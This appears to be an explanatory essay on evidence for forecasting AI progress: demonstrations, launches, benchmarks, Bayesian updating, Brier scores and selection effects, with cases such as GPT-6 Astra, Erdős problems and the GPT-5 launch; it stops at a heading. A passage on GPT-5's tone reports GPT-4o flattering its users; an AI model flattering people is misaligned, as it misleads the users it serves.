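# Evidence for forecasting AI progress: demonstrations, products, benchmarks and task-level measurement

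## What AI forecasts claim and how evidence bears on them

AI forecasting is the attempt to predict what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do, when, and with what consequences. Researchers, companies, investors and governments all make forecasts, some with statistical models and some on judgement alone. Serious forecasters give dates for the same milestone that differ by decades, partly because they weigh the evidence differently. Much of the disagreement also arises because they use the same name for different things.

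On 3 September 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, released a model named GPT-6 Astra. The launch page, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, lists perfect or near-perfect scores on three difficult tests and many jobs that the model can do on an ordinary computer, from filling in forms to installing software. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that this might turn out to be the model that marked the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system as capable as a person across the board, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Three days later Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that AGI had arrived. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of current AI, replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely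 Competent* recounts the exchange. Axios cautioned that nobody yet knew how well Astra would do computer work in the real world without critical errors. In *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, Forlini (2026) told Fortune's readers not to expect this way of working in every office overnight.

Most of these statements are compatible. Brockman was talking about what the model can do, Axios about how often it goes wrong, and Forlini about how many people will use it. Only Huang and Marcus directly contradict each other, and they had not agreed on a definition of the word.

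### Four things a forecast can be about

According to Axios, OpenAI claims that Astra can do tasks such as filling out a draft tax return from a W-2, the form on which an American employer reports a worker's wages. Someone could make four separate predictions about this task.

A prediction about AI tax preparation may concern capability, meaning whether any AI system can produce a correct return at all. One correct return, checked by an accountant, settles that. A prediction about reliability concerns how often the returns are correct across all the households that might ask, including those with complications such as two jobs and a divorce. A prediction about adoption concerns the share of taxpayers and accountants who hand the job over to AI. A prediction about economic effect concerns whether tax preparation then gets cheaper, how many preparers keep their jobs, and whether output per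 worker measurably rises.

Evidence for any one of these is weak evidence for the next. A model can be capable of a task, for example, without being reliable at it. Astra scored 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, a test of whether a model can carry out a multi-step workflow, against 18.1 per cent for OpenAI's previous model. That is a large gain, but with a score of 41.4 per cent, OpenAI could still fill an hour of film with workflows that Astra really completes, and a customer who bought the model because of the film would see it often fail.

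Reliability does not guarantee adoption either. If a system gets 95 per cent of tax returns right and a firm gives it 200 a day, ten will be wrong. The firm doesn't know which ten, so somebody has to check all 200, and whether the system is worth having depends on how long a check takes compared with doing the return from scratch. Adoption also depends on who pays the penalty for a mistake, and people dislike changing how they work. Yet people sometimes adopt tools before they are reliable, because mistakes do little harm in some uses. Even wide adoption can have little economic effect, since a tool can reach every desk in a country and save only a few minutes a day on a small part of each job.

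The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, argues that people arrive at wildly wrong dates by jumping between stages like these. He estimates that going from a new research idea to a solid laboratory demonstration takes ten to twenty years, that working software typically takes twenty years or more to spread, and that reshaping an economy takes over fifty years of continuous use at scale. Hype develops much faster than any of these. His best example is the self-driving car. In 1987 he attended a talk that showed one driving on a freeway outside Munich, and in 2012 he first rode in a forerunner of today's Waymo taxis. Waymo now has a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, still a tiny fraction of the cars in that city.

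The distinction is sound, but the durations are more doubtful. Brooks chose his own examples, and a list of technologies that spread quickly would give shorter durations. When a reader suggested that the cycles might be getting shorter, he replied that people in all of his examples had made the same "this time is different" mistake. He may be right, but the claim that AI will spread at the old speed is itself a forecast, and it needs data on adoption as much as the opposite claim does. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's remark that models grow more impressive at the rate the fast forecasters predict and more useful at the rate the slow ones do. Epoch AI largely agrees, but gives AI companies' revenue as a possible counterexample, since it grew faster than even the optimists had expected.

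People who doubt AI progress can make the reverse mistake of treating low adoption as proof that a system cannot do the work. If few accountants use Astra next spring, it may still be able to do their work.

The term AGI hides these distinctions because its definitions set different requirements. OpenAI's Charter, quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work", which requires reliability across a huge range of jobs. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds tests of reasoning, defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. This definition concerns learning rather than the labour market. Astra scored 99.9 per cent on the foundation's own test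 under one set of conditions, but the foundation declined to call it AGI because the test consists of closed puzzles with fixed rules. Marcus takes a similar view of benchmark scores in general, according to Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026). Forrester complains, with some justification, that Marcus has also changed his own standard, replacing a definition he helped to write with a more demanding list of ten requirements.

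A checkable forecast needs a target, a date and a probability. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) comes close to this standard. Its target is an "Automated Coder", the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The company's choice would therefore settle whether the target had been reached. One of the project's forecasters moved his median date from late 2029 to mid 2028, which means he saw a 50% chance of reaching the target by then.

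### The kinds of evidence

Forecasters draw on six kinds of evidence. A demonstration shows a system succeeding at something, usually an example chosen by whoever presents it. A product launch makes a system available to customers on stated terms and at a stated price. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule. It lets people compare systems, but it may not measure the ability it is named for. Task-level measurement involves running a system repeatedly on defined tasks of known difficulty and recording how often it succeeds. This can yield a time horizon, which is the length of task at which the system succeeds at a stated rate. Field evidence is data on what AI does in real work, from experiments or records of use. A leading indicator is a quantity, such as the computing power used in training, that changes before the outcome in question and helps predict it.

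### How far evidence should move a forecast

Someone who meets a new piece of evidence has to decide how much to change her mind. The tool for this is the likelihood ratio: how much more probable the observation is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. Bayes' rule, in the odds form that the University of Dundee's *3.11 Bayes' rule* gives, then takes one line:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

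Prior odds are the odds before the evidence came in, and posterior odds are the odds after it.

Yudkowsky (2016), in *Introduction to Bayes' rule*, gives the example of a medical test. There are four healthy patients for every sick one, so the prior odds of sickness are 1 to 4. The test is positive for 90 per cent of sick patients and 30 per cent of healthy ones, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 3. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives odds of 3 to 4, or a probability of about 43 per cent. A patient who tests positive is therefore still more likely to be healthy than sick, even though the test detects 90 per cent of sick patients.

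The strength of a piece of evidence depends on which hypotheses are being compared, but people tend to ask only how well it fits their own hypothesis and forget to ask how well it fits the alternative. An impressive test score fits the view that AI will transform the economy by 2035. It may fit the opposing view almost as well, if people who hold that view also expect clever systems that businesses are slow to adopt. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, and the score should hardly change anyone's mind on that question, even though it may be very strong evidence that the system can solve a certain kind of problem.

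People can update correctly on the same evidence and still disagree, either because they started from different odds or because they dispute the likelihood ratio. With a ratio of 3, someone who started at odds of 4 to 1 in favour ends at 12 to 1, or 92 per cent, while someone who started at 1 to 4 ends at 3 to 4, or 43 per cent. Epoch AI points out that a person can expect human-level AI to come late without expecting slow progress on benchmarks, because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to it. New benchmark scores won't resolve that kind of disagreement, which Epoch AI sees as a crucial difference between the forecasters Eli Lifland, who expects human-level AI early, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that it will take several decades.

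We can multiply the likelihood ratios from several pieces of evidence only if each piece adds information that the others don't contain. A score on OpenAI's launch page, a newspaper story that repeats the score and an investor's post that links to the story count as one observation.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Bayes' rule describes how a forecaster should update her probabilities on new evidence, but following it doesn't guarantee that those probabilities are accurate. Checking their accuracy requires comparing them with outcomes. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70 per cent of the events to which she gives a 70 per cent probability happen. A single forecast can't be calibrated or uncalibrated. If she gives an event 70 per cent and it doesn't happen, her probability may still have been exactly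 right.

The Brier score is the usual single measure of forecast accuracy. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The example below uses an invented forecaster with three questions.

| Will it happen by 30 June? | Stated probability | Outcome | Squared difference |
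|---|---|---|---|
| A new model leads a named benchmark | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| A named company cuts its prices | 0.7 | 0 | 0.49 |
| A named parliament passes an AI law | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |

The squared differences add up to 0.54, and dividing by three gives a Brier score of 0.18. A perfect forecaster would score 0, and answering 50 per cent to everything always scores 0.25. Nearly all of this forecaster's penalty comes from the price cut, where she was fairly confident and wrong.

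Glenn Brier devised the score for the United States Weather Bureau in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). He wanted a rule that wouldn't let forecasters improve their expected score by stating a probability they didn't believe, and squaring the error achieves this. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who believes an event is 70 per cent likely, and says so, expects a score of 0.21. If he says 100 per cent to sound decisive, he expects 0.30.

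Brier also saw that good calibration is not enough. In his worked example it rained on three occasions out of ten, so a forecaster who said 30 per cent every time would have been perfectly calibrated without helping anyone tell which occasions would be wet. On the modern scale, which halves Brier's original scores, that forecaster gets 0.21. The actual forecasts, which gave rain a higher chance on some occasions than on others, get a better score of about 0.10. Similarly, if about a third of all AI questions of the form "will this happen by December?" turn out yes, a person who answers 33 per cent to every one is calibrated but may know nothing about AI. A forecaster's score therefore means little unless it is compared with the score of a simple rule on the same questions.

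Two limits on forecasting track records matter particularly for AI. Nobody can yet score a forecast about 2045, and success at predicting next year's benchmark results, which measure capability, may not carry over to predicting adoption or economic effects.

### Selection

A Brier score can also mislead if it leaves out some forecasts. A pundit who made 23 predictions but mentions only three correct ones appears to have a perfect record. This kind of selection affects evidence about AI at least as much as it affects pundits. Before giving weight to a result, a forecaster needs to know who chose it and out of how many attempts.

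OpenAI showed reporters a video of a person directing Astra by voice, which Forlini describes as seamless but staged. Suppose a viewer starts out thinking there is a 20 per cent chance that Astra handles such jobs reliably. A company can usually find one smooth run to film, so she might put the chance of seeing a video like this at 95 per cent if Astra is reliable and 90 per cent if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.06, which raises her probability from 20 per cent to 21. Even if the video is entirely honest, it is weak evidence because she would probably have seen one like it either way.

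Developers also select which scores to report, and readers can sometimes trace how. OpenAI states in its notes that the scores it reports are "the maximum at any effort", effort being a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts. On the ARC Prize Foundation's test, Astra's headline figure of 99.9 per cent is the highest of twelve results that the foundation published, from six effort settings under each of two harnesses (a harness is the software around a model that gives it tools and manages its memory). The choice of harness made a large difference, since the best result under the foundation's standard harness was 62.7 per cent. Effort made little difference under the harness that gave 99.9 per cent, where the lowest result was 96.7. OpenAI's own tables do include some unflattering scores, showing Astra behind a rival, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, on two well-known measures.

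Critics and customers also select what they report. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found that it could solve extremely hard problems but was poor at working out what its user wanted, and he reports that most of the feedback was negative. This is useful testimony about reliability from people with no product to sell. But people with a complaint post more readily than people who had no trouble, and a collection of posts can't show how many times the model was used in total.

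## What a demonstration shows

How much a forecaster can learn from a chosen success depends on how many other attempts failed. Suppose a company has built either a weak system, which fills in a tax return correctly 5 per cent of the time, or a strong one, which does so 90 per cent of the time. The company shows a correct return, and an onlooker has to judge which system it has.

If the company announced the attempt beforehand and made only one, a success is 18 times as probable with the strong system as with the weak one, because 0.90 divided by 0.05 is 18. That is the likelihood ratio. But the company may have made 50 attempts in private and shown the best. For a system that succeeds with probability p on each try,

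P(at least one success in n tries) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.05 and n = 50, this probability is 92 per cent, so even the weak system would very probably have produced something to show. The strong system is practically certain to, so the likelihood ratio falls to 1/0.92, or about 1.08. Someone who initially gave a 20 per cent chance that the company had the strong system should raise that estimate to 82 per cent after the announced attempt, but only to 21 per cent after the chosen video.

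| Attempts behind the success shown | Chance that the weak system has a success to show | Likelihood ratio for the strong system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 18 |
| 5 | 23% | 4.4 |
| 10 | 40% | 2.5 |
| 20 | 64% | 1.6 |
| 50 | 92% | 1.08 |

A demonstration loses most of its value as evidence if it took five attempts to film. A viewer can discount it without suspecting dishonesty, because retakes are normal.

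An announced live attempt is informative because the company risks failing in public, and a failure would be 9.5 times as probable with the weak system.

### When one success is strong evidence

The formula also shows when selection does no harm. If a system can't do a task at all, p is zero, and no number of private attempts will produce a success. One real success therefore refutes the claim that the system can't do the task at all, however carefully someone selected that success. But an apparent success may not be real, because the check may be faulty, the system may have copied the answer, or a person may have done the hard part. An observer who puts the chance of such a false success at 1 in 100 can still get a likelihood ratio of nearly 100 from a single case.

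A demonstration changes a forecast only if people doubted that the task was possible. Hardly anyone still doubts that an AI system can fill in a tax return, so another video of one doing so barely changes a forecast. Solving a famous open problem in mathematics was more informative because people had doubted that an AI system could do it.

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a claim by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The proof was 18 pages long. A later project rewrote it in Lean, a programming language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem that the 18-page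 version could cite.

Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs the website that catalogues Erdős's problems. He had criticised people for using them to measure AI progress, because many of those that AI solved were obscure and needed only small changes to well-known techniques. Yet Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, call the unit distance result and two others a watershed. Bloom's change of mind carries some weight because he knew the problems well. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many other problems the company tried first, but that hardly matters to the question of whether AI can do such work at all. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes results of this kind as "an existence proof".

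A mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement in Lean matches the original problem and judge whether the answer matters, as SiliconANGLE (2026) explained when OpenAI published ten more results with Lean certificates in August. Lean doesn't check novelty either. OpenAI said in its press release that there had been no progress on the main result for any of the ten problems in at least a decade. Experts who read the paper told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent work without properly citing it.

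An earlier claim by OpenAI staff was more completely wrong. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then the company's vice-president for science, posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". He deleted the post after other researchers objected, but The Decoder recorded its wording. Bloom explained that GPT-5 had found published papers that already solved the problems, which his website had listed as open only because he didn't know of those papers. The literature search was useful, but a system that couldn't prove anything new could have produced the same ten answers, so the claim was not evidence either way about whether AI could solve open problems. The unit distance result came seven months later.

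Even a sound proof supports only some forecasts. In July 2026, Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal that year, predicted that AI would become superhuman at mathematics within a few years and would propose conjectures and definitions as well as proofs. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) replies that correct proofs alone don't justify this prediction, because mathematicians also want to find significant truths and understand how they connect. Proofs are good evidence for one part of Tsimerman's prediction, but his claims about conjectures and definitions need separate evidence.

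### Counting the attempts

For most announced successes, outsiders don't know the number of attempts. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, complains that "successes are announced and failures are not", and that companies often also leave out the computing cost and the amount of human help. Adamczewski, who works at Epoch AI, and Bloom call the result "a numerator without a denominator". They built their benchmark to provide the missing number of attempts.

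Bloom picked 68 of the 652 problems still open on his website, those he considered the most interesting and difficult. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with a $300 budget and a 72-hour limit, and works without internet access or human guidance. An attempt counts only if it produces a proof or disproof that passes Lean's checks. Epoch AI ran five models. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems (3 per cent), and the other four models solved none.

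Epoch AI then let Astra try again, with larger budgets and changes to the set-up. Across all attempts, it solved five problems at least once. A press release could truthfully have said that Astra solved five significant open problems, the cheapest for $47. But the whole effort cost over $220,000, or more than $44,000 for each problem solved, compared with about $20,000 for the original run.

The repeated attempts also show a weakness in the arithmetic of the tax example, which assumed that every attempt had the same chance of success. Astra solved one problem in all six attempts, another in all four, and three more in some attempts but not others. It made 172 attempts at the remaining problems without solving any of them. The 3 per cent therefore describes the list of problems far better than it describes a single attempt, because Astra could solve a few of the problems almost every time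 and most of them not at all, at least at these budgets.

A company can therefore select by choosing the task instead of choosing the best attempt. If it knows which problem its model solves every time, it can announce an attempt at that problem in advance, invite an audience and succeed, but the audience will learn very little about how the model performs on other problems. The likelihood ratio of 18 applies only when somebody else picks the task.

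The First Proof project comes closer to that. Working mathematicians contribute research problems that they have solved but never posted online. In an early round in February 2026, anyone could try to solve ten of them within a week. Scientific American covered the outcome in *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*. In the second round, the organisers ran four AI systems themselves and had experts referee the answers. According to Tao, seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade. That is impressive, but the count includes any problem that at least one of the four systems solved, so a single system may have done worse.

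Forecasters can also go wrong by treating a low solve rate under a fixed budget as a limit on what AI can do. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, about two months after the original run. Many of those solutions came from OpenAI's 6 October release of 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model.

For that release, OpenAI disclosed roughly how many problems it had tried, which is much more than outsiders usually learn. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI posed roughly 4,000 problems to the model and published the results it judged significant enough, in 372 groups of related papers. That is about one group for every eleven problems, but the ratio isn't a success rate, because OpenAI left out results it thought minor and included some partial solutions.

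Checking was the weaker part of the release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day. A sign error had broken an argument in one of them, and the other two relied on it. A company representative said that about half of the results had gone out without full verification, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field and said that only seven seemed relevant to him and only one had a formal check, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Three withdrawals out of 722 is a small number, but it includes only the errors OpenAI had found by then, so the Lean-checked results deserve much more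 weight than the rest.

### The Bun port

Few kinds of work allow a check as strict as Lean's. Software sometimes comes close, because programmers write automatic tests that a program must pass. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes how he used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. The port took 11 days in May, and Sumner estimates that a small team of engineers would have needed a full year.

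Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how patterns in the old code should look in the new language, then tried the method on three files before running it on all 1,448. Within two minutes the instances of Claude were disrupting one another's work with commands that stored away or reset changes, and he had to change their instructions. Once the process ran smoothly, one instance wrote each piece of code and at least two others checked it for faults. For most of the 11 days Sumner read the output himself, and when he found a problem he had Claude change the process instead of patching the code by hand.

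Bun already had a test suite containing a million assertions, or individual checks on what the program does. The tests were written in a third language, so they worked unchanged on the new version. On 9 May Sumner posted that 99.8 per cent of the suite passed. devtake's *Jarred Sumner rewrote 960,000 lines of Bun from Zig to Rust* also quotes his warning that there was "a very high chance" that he would throw all the code away, but he kept it. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has used the Rust version since 17 June and that "barely anyone noticed". The job would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices.

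This is strong evidence that such a port is possible. Sumner hadn't expected it to work, the tests existed before anyone thought of the demonstration, and the new program went out to real users. Some caution is reasonable because Anthropic owns Bun, employs Sumner and sells Claude. But it would be hard to fake a program that so many people run every day.

The port is much weaker evidence of how often such projects succeed. Sumner reports one port, and nobody has published a list of similar projects that others started and abandoned. The conditions were also unusually good, because the old program served as an exact specification and the man in charge had written its first version. Plenty of business software has few tests, and the people who understood it have left. A forecaster estimating how fast AI could replace that kind of software would learn more from ten ordinary ports chosen in advance.

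### Performance and competence

In a 2017 essay on mistakes in predicting AI, Brooks, the roboticist discussed earlier, described this kind of overreach as confusing performance, which is what the audience sees, with competence, which is the range of related things the performer could also do. When a person performs a task well, we infer a wider competence, and we are usually right. Someone who says that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park can also say roughly how far a Frisbee flies and whether it is edible. The image-captioning programs of the time could write the same caption but could not answer either question.

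The Frisbee example no longer works, because current chatbots answer such questions easily. The inference is still unsafe in robotics. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) describes meeting one of Waymo's driverless taxis on the steep street where he lives. A large delivery lorry was unloading a nine-foot pallet, and the taxi was about to squeeze past on the side where the load stuck out. He walked towards the car until it backed off, but it tried again twice. He thinks any human driver would have understood the situation and turned round. A single anecdote can't show how often Waymo's cars get into trouble, but it does show that a car can drive smoothly in ordinary traffic without understanding a street as a human driver would.

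Brooks is harsher about humanoid robots. He doesn't count a dance as practical work if the robot repeats the same moves in a room where nothing changes. He adds in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that the "homes" in promotional films are sets with wide, clear walkways and no people. At the start of 2026 he observed that companies showed robots handling objects on their own only in videos, and that whenever they demonstrated object handling in person, a human controlled the robot remotely.

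If that is accurate, it suggests that the robots often fail without an operator. A company whose robot worked 90 per cent of the time could risk a live show, while one whose robot worked 5 per cent of the time would film it and bring an operator to the trade fair. There are also innocent explanations, such as safety rules at public events. Brooks's company sells wheeled robots to warehouses, so he has a commercial interest, and "all" is hard to verify. But he quotes a Wall Street Journal report from December 2025 in which several chief executives and engineers at humanoid companies said that the robots were not yet useful products. Their testimony is more persuasive than his because they had a commercial interest in saying the opposite.

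### From demonstration to use

Brooks describes a solid demonstration as "one that works again and again", and he considers even that only the start. On 1 January 2018 he published a long list of dated predictions, which he has promised to review every year until 2050. For a few robots, he gave separate "no earlier than" dates for the laboratory demonstration and the product.

| What the robot does | Laboratory demonstration | Product | State of progress in mid-2026, according to Brooks |
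|---|---|---|---|
| Gets around almost any American home, with its stairs and clutter | 2026 | Expensive: 2030. Affordable: 2035 | No demonstration yet |
| Carries a parcel from the van to inside the front door | 2025 | In use: 2028 | No plausible demonstration yet |

On this schedule, a forecaster who saw a robot cross a cluttered living room tomorrow would still expect to wait about four years for a product that rich people could buy and nine for one that most people could. These estimates are one expert's judgement, not a measured average, but splitting the prediction this way shows which part a new demonstration should change.

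Driverless cars give the longest record of such a gap. Brooks says people began to take the idea seriously as a practical one only when an American military research agency held a race for robot cars in a mock city, 20 years after the 1987 talk about the Munich car. By 2017 driverless cars seemed close. Brooks collected 20 predictions that executives had made by then. Eighteen were for dates up to 2025, and he reports that none of those had come true by the start of 2026. The list shows that people with working prototypes can be wrong by many years, but not how well executives predict in general, because Brooks chose what to include.

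Cruise, which belonged to General Motors, was the first company to run a regular driverless taxi service in an American city centre. General Motors suspended the service in late 2023, after one of the cars dragged an injured pedestrian along the road, and closed the company a year later. Waymo did better and was operating in five American cities in 2025, with roughly 1,800 cars by an outside estimate that August. It promised five more cities for 2026. Brooks expected Waymo to keep that promise, although he reports that it stopped driving on freeways in May 2026 after several safety incidents.

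Waymo's cars also depend on remote staff whom passengers never see. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, the cars came to thousands of dead traffic lights. Waymo had designed them to treat such a junction as a four-way stop, but sometimes to send staff a request for confirmation first. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog built up, and stationary cars blocked junctions. On an ordinary day, the same arrangement works well enough that a ride looks entirely automatic. Anyone forecasting how fast such a service will grow needs to know how many cars one remote worker can support, but the companies don't publish how often the cars need help.

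### How well Brooks's own predictions have done

Brooks's most interesting miss is his 2018 prediction that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. He acknowledges that Waymo had a service that "looks and feels like this" in San Francisco eight years before that date, but he doesn't mark the prediction wrong. He argues that people in 2018 understood "driverless" to mean that no human would intervene, and Waymo's cars get help from humans. He puts such cases in a category he invented, "hemming and hawing", for things that seem to have arrived early but aren't what their promoters promised.

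Brooks has a point about the technology, and the hidden staff matter a great deal to the economics, but his strict reading is hard to defend as a way of scoring forecasts. His prediction didn't mention remote help, and he added the category seven years later. He also doesn't apply the strict reading consistently. He had predicted that driverless taxis wouldn't reach 50 big American cities before 2028, and for that prediction he counts services with remote operators, because he is sure he will win anyway. Under the ordinary meaning of the words, his prediction about free choice of pick-up points was wrong.

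The phrase "no earlier than" also makes Brooks's predictions easier to get right. If nobody ever builds a home robot, all his dates for it will have been correct, and someone who wrote "no earlier than 2100" beside every technology on his list would have an almost perfect record. But Brooks says his product dates for the home robot are "in real danger" because progress is too slow, which makes sense only if he also meant them as estimates of when the robot would arrive. He gave no probabilities, so nobody can compute a Brier score for his predictions.

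His record still has value. In 2018 readers told him that he was absurdly pessimistic for saying that electric cars wouldn't reach 30 per cent of American sales before 2027, and in 2025 the share was under 8.5 per cent. He also reports what surprised him, including the launch rate of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket and the emergence of large language models as the next big thing in AI. The Falcon 9 had flown 46 times when he made his predictions and 582 times eight years later. Total flights grew by 38 per cent a year, even though rockets are among the hardest hardware to build.

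### Whether software now spreads faster

Falcon 9 shows that Brooks's time scales are not laws, and the case against them is stronger for software. His main software example is the operating system Linux, which dates from 1991 and which Microsoft adopted in 2012. But Microsoft sold the leading competitor and had more reason than anyone to resist Linux, so its adoption marks the end of the process. Brooks himself says every computer science student had heard of Linux within five years. The start of a time scale is just as open to dispute. He counts sixty years of research behind today's language models, which fits a start in 1960, when the kind of artificial neuron still in use became established. Counting from the first mathematical neurons in 1943 would give about eighty. Elsewhere he dates the key paper to 2017 and general recognition to 2023, six years later. He could answer that the 2017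 paper was a late improvement on old ideas, and there is no neutral way to decide where an idea begins.

The Bun port is a recent case of fast distribution. The first Rust code dates from 4 May 2026, and by 17 June the new version was running on the computers of everyone who installed the latest Claude Code. It could spread in six weeks because users didn't have to change the way they worked, which is the slow step Brooks describes when a business adopts a new tool. The case therefore supports a short delay for AI that is added to a product people already have, but it gives no reason to expect the same speed from an accountancy firm that must decide who checks the returns and who answers for the mistakes.

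## What a product launch shows

A product launch avoids one weakness of a demonstration, because customers choose the tasks and the company can't keep the failures private. But customers' opinions of a product depend on more than the underlying model. They also depend on its price, speed and default settings, on which of several models answers a given person, and on how the product compares with what the company promised. Public opinion about AI can therefore change sharply while the best available system stays the same or improves.

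### The GPT-5 launch

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and anticipation of its successor grew for more than two years. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* traces the delays, during which OpenAI released other models, including o3 in April 2025. Futurism recalled that in February 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would be similar to the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. On the eve of the launch he posted a picture of the Death Star, the planet-destroying space station from Star Wars, according to Field (2025), in *GPT-5 failed the hype test*. On 7 August he told viewers that using GPT-5 was like talking to "a legitimate PhD level expert in anything". OpenAI promised "a significant leap in intelligence over all our previous models" on its launch page, *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025).

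On the same day, OpenAI removed several older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o, which had been the default for most users. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, identified this as the biggest single complaint. Some people had built their work around a particular model. Others missed GPT-4o's warmth, and one wrote that it had helped them through anxiety and depression. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that this post, which accused OpenAI of a bait-and-switch, drew 10,000 upvotes. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

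Press reviews of GPT-5 were harsh. Futurism collected them five days after the launch, including Axios's judgement that the model had "landed with a thud". The New Yorker's introduction to *What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* (2025) called GPT-5 the latest product to suggest that progress on large language models "has stalled". In *GPT-5: Overdue, overhyped and underwhelming*, the critic Gary Marcus reported that bettors on Polymarket had cut OpenAI's chance of having the best model at the end of August from 75 per cent to 14 within an hour. He took the launch as proof that making models larger would never lead to AGI. The negative view soon spread to Washington. Mowshowitz's *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment* quotes an AI policy specialist who said that people who barely used AI kept asking what would happen now that GPT-5 was a failure.

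### Why GPT-5 felt worse than it was

"GPT-5" was a name for several models. Some were quick and cheap, while others were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A program called a router chose between them for each message (Goldman 2025, *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*). On launch day the router broke for several hours, and Altman admitted in a post that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result (quoted in Willison 2025). Fixing the router made the product seem smarter overnight, although the models were the same.

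Even when the router worked, it gave people very different products. The business professor Ethan Mollick, whom Willison quotes, complained that a user who asked GPT-5 a question sometimes got the best AI available and sometimes one of the worst. On the ranking he cited, GPT-5 came first at its highest reasoning setting, but at its lowest it ranked below GPT-4.1, which OpenAI had just withdrawn. Subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan could send 100 messages every three hours before a smaller model took over, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman responds to GPT-5 backlash, outlines next steps* (2025). Such a limit changes heavy users' opinion of the product but has no effect on what the best model can do.

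Some of the complaints about GPT-5's tone concerned a deliberate correction. GPT-4o flattered its users, and OpenAI had cut the share of flattering responses from 14.5 per cent to under 6, according to VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT-5 vs GPT-4o*. Surge AI, a company that sells training data to AI developers, asked 490 paid evaluators to compare the two models in 850 conversations about personal matters, without telling them which was which. The evaluators preferred GPT-4o in 48 per cent of the conversations and GPT-5 in 43 per cent. Surge AI calls this a clear preference, but a gap at least that large would occur about one time in eight if the evaluators had no real preference. VentureBeat's article also describes an informal blind test in which a slight majority of the people who posted their results preferred GPT-5. Neither test used GPT-5's reasoning, and both suggest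 that the two models were close in ordinary conversation, despite the uproar.

People also judged GPT-5 against whatever they had used before. Fewer than 1 per cent of free users had been using a reasoning model on any given day before the launch, according to figures from Altman that Willison recorded. Free users whose questions now went to a reasoning model got a large improvement over GPT-4o. On a coding test that VentureBeat cites, GPT-5 scored 74.9 per cent and GPT-4o 30.8. Programmers who already used o3 every day noticed much less improvement.

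The name GPT-5 made this worse. The forecaster Peter Wildeford argues in *GPT-5: a small step for intelligence, a giant leap for normal people* that OpenAI should have given that name to o1, its first reasoning model. The public would then have seen a dramatic GPT-5 followed by a routine update, even though the models and their release dates would have been the same.

### What METR measured

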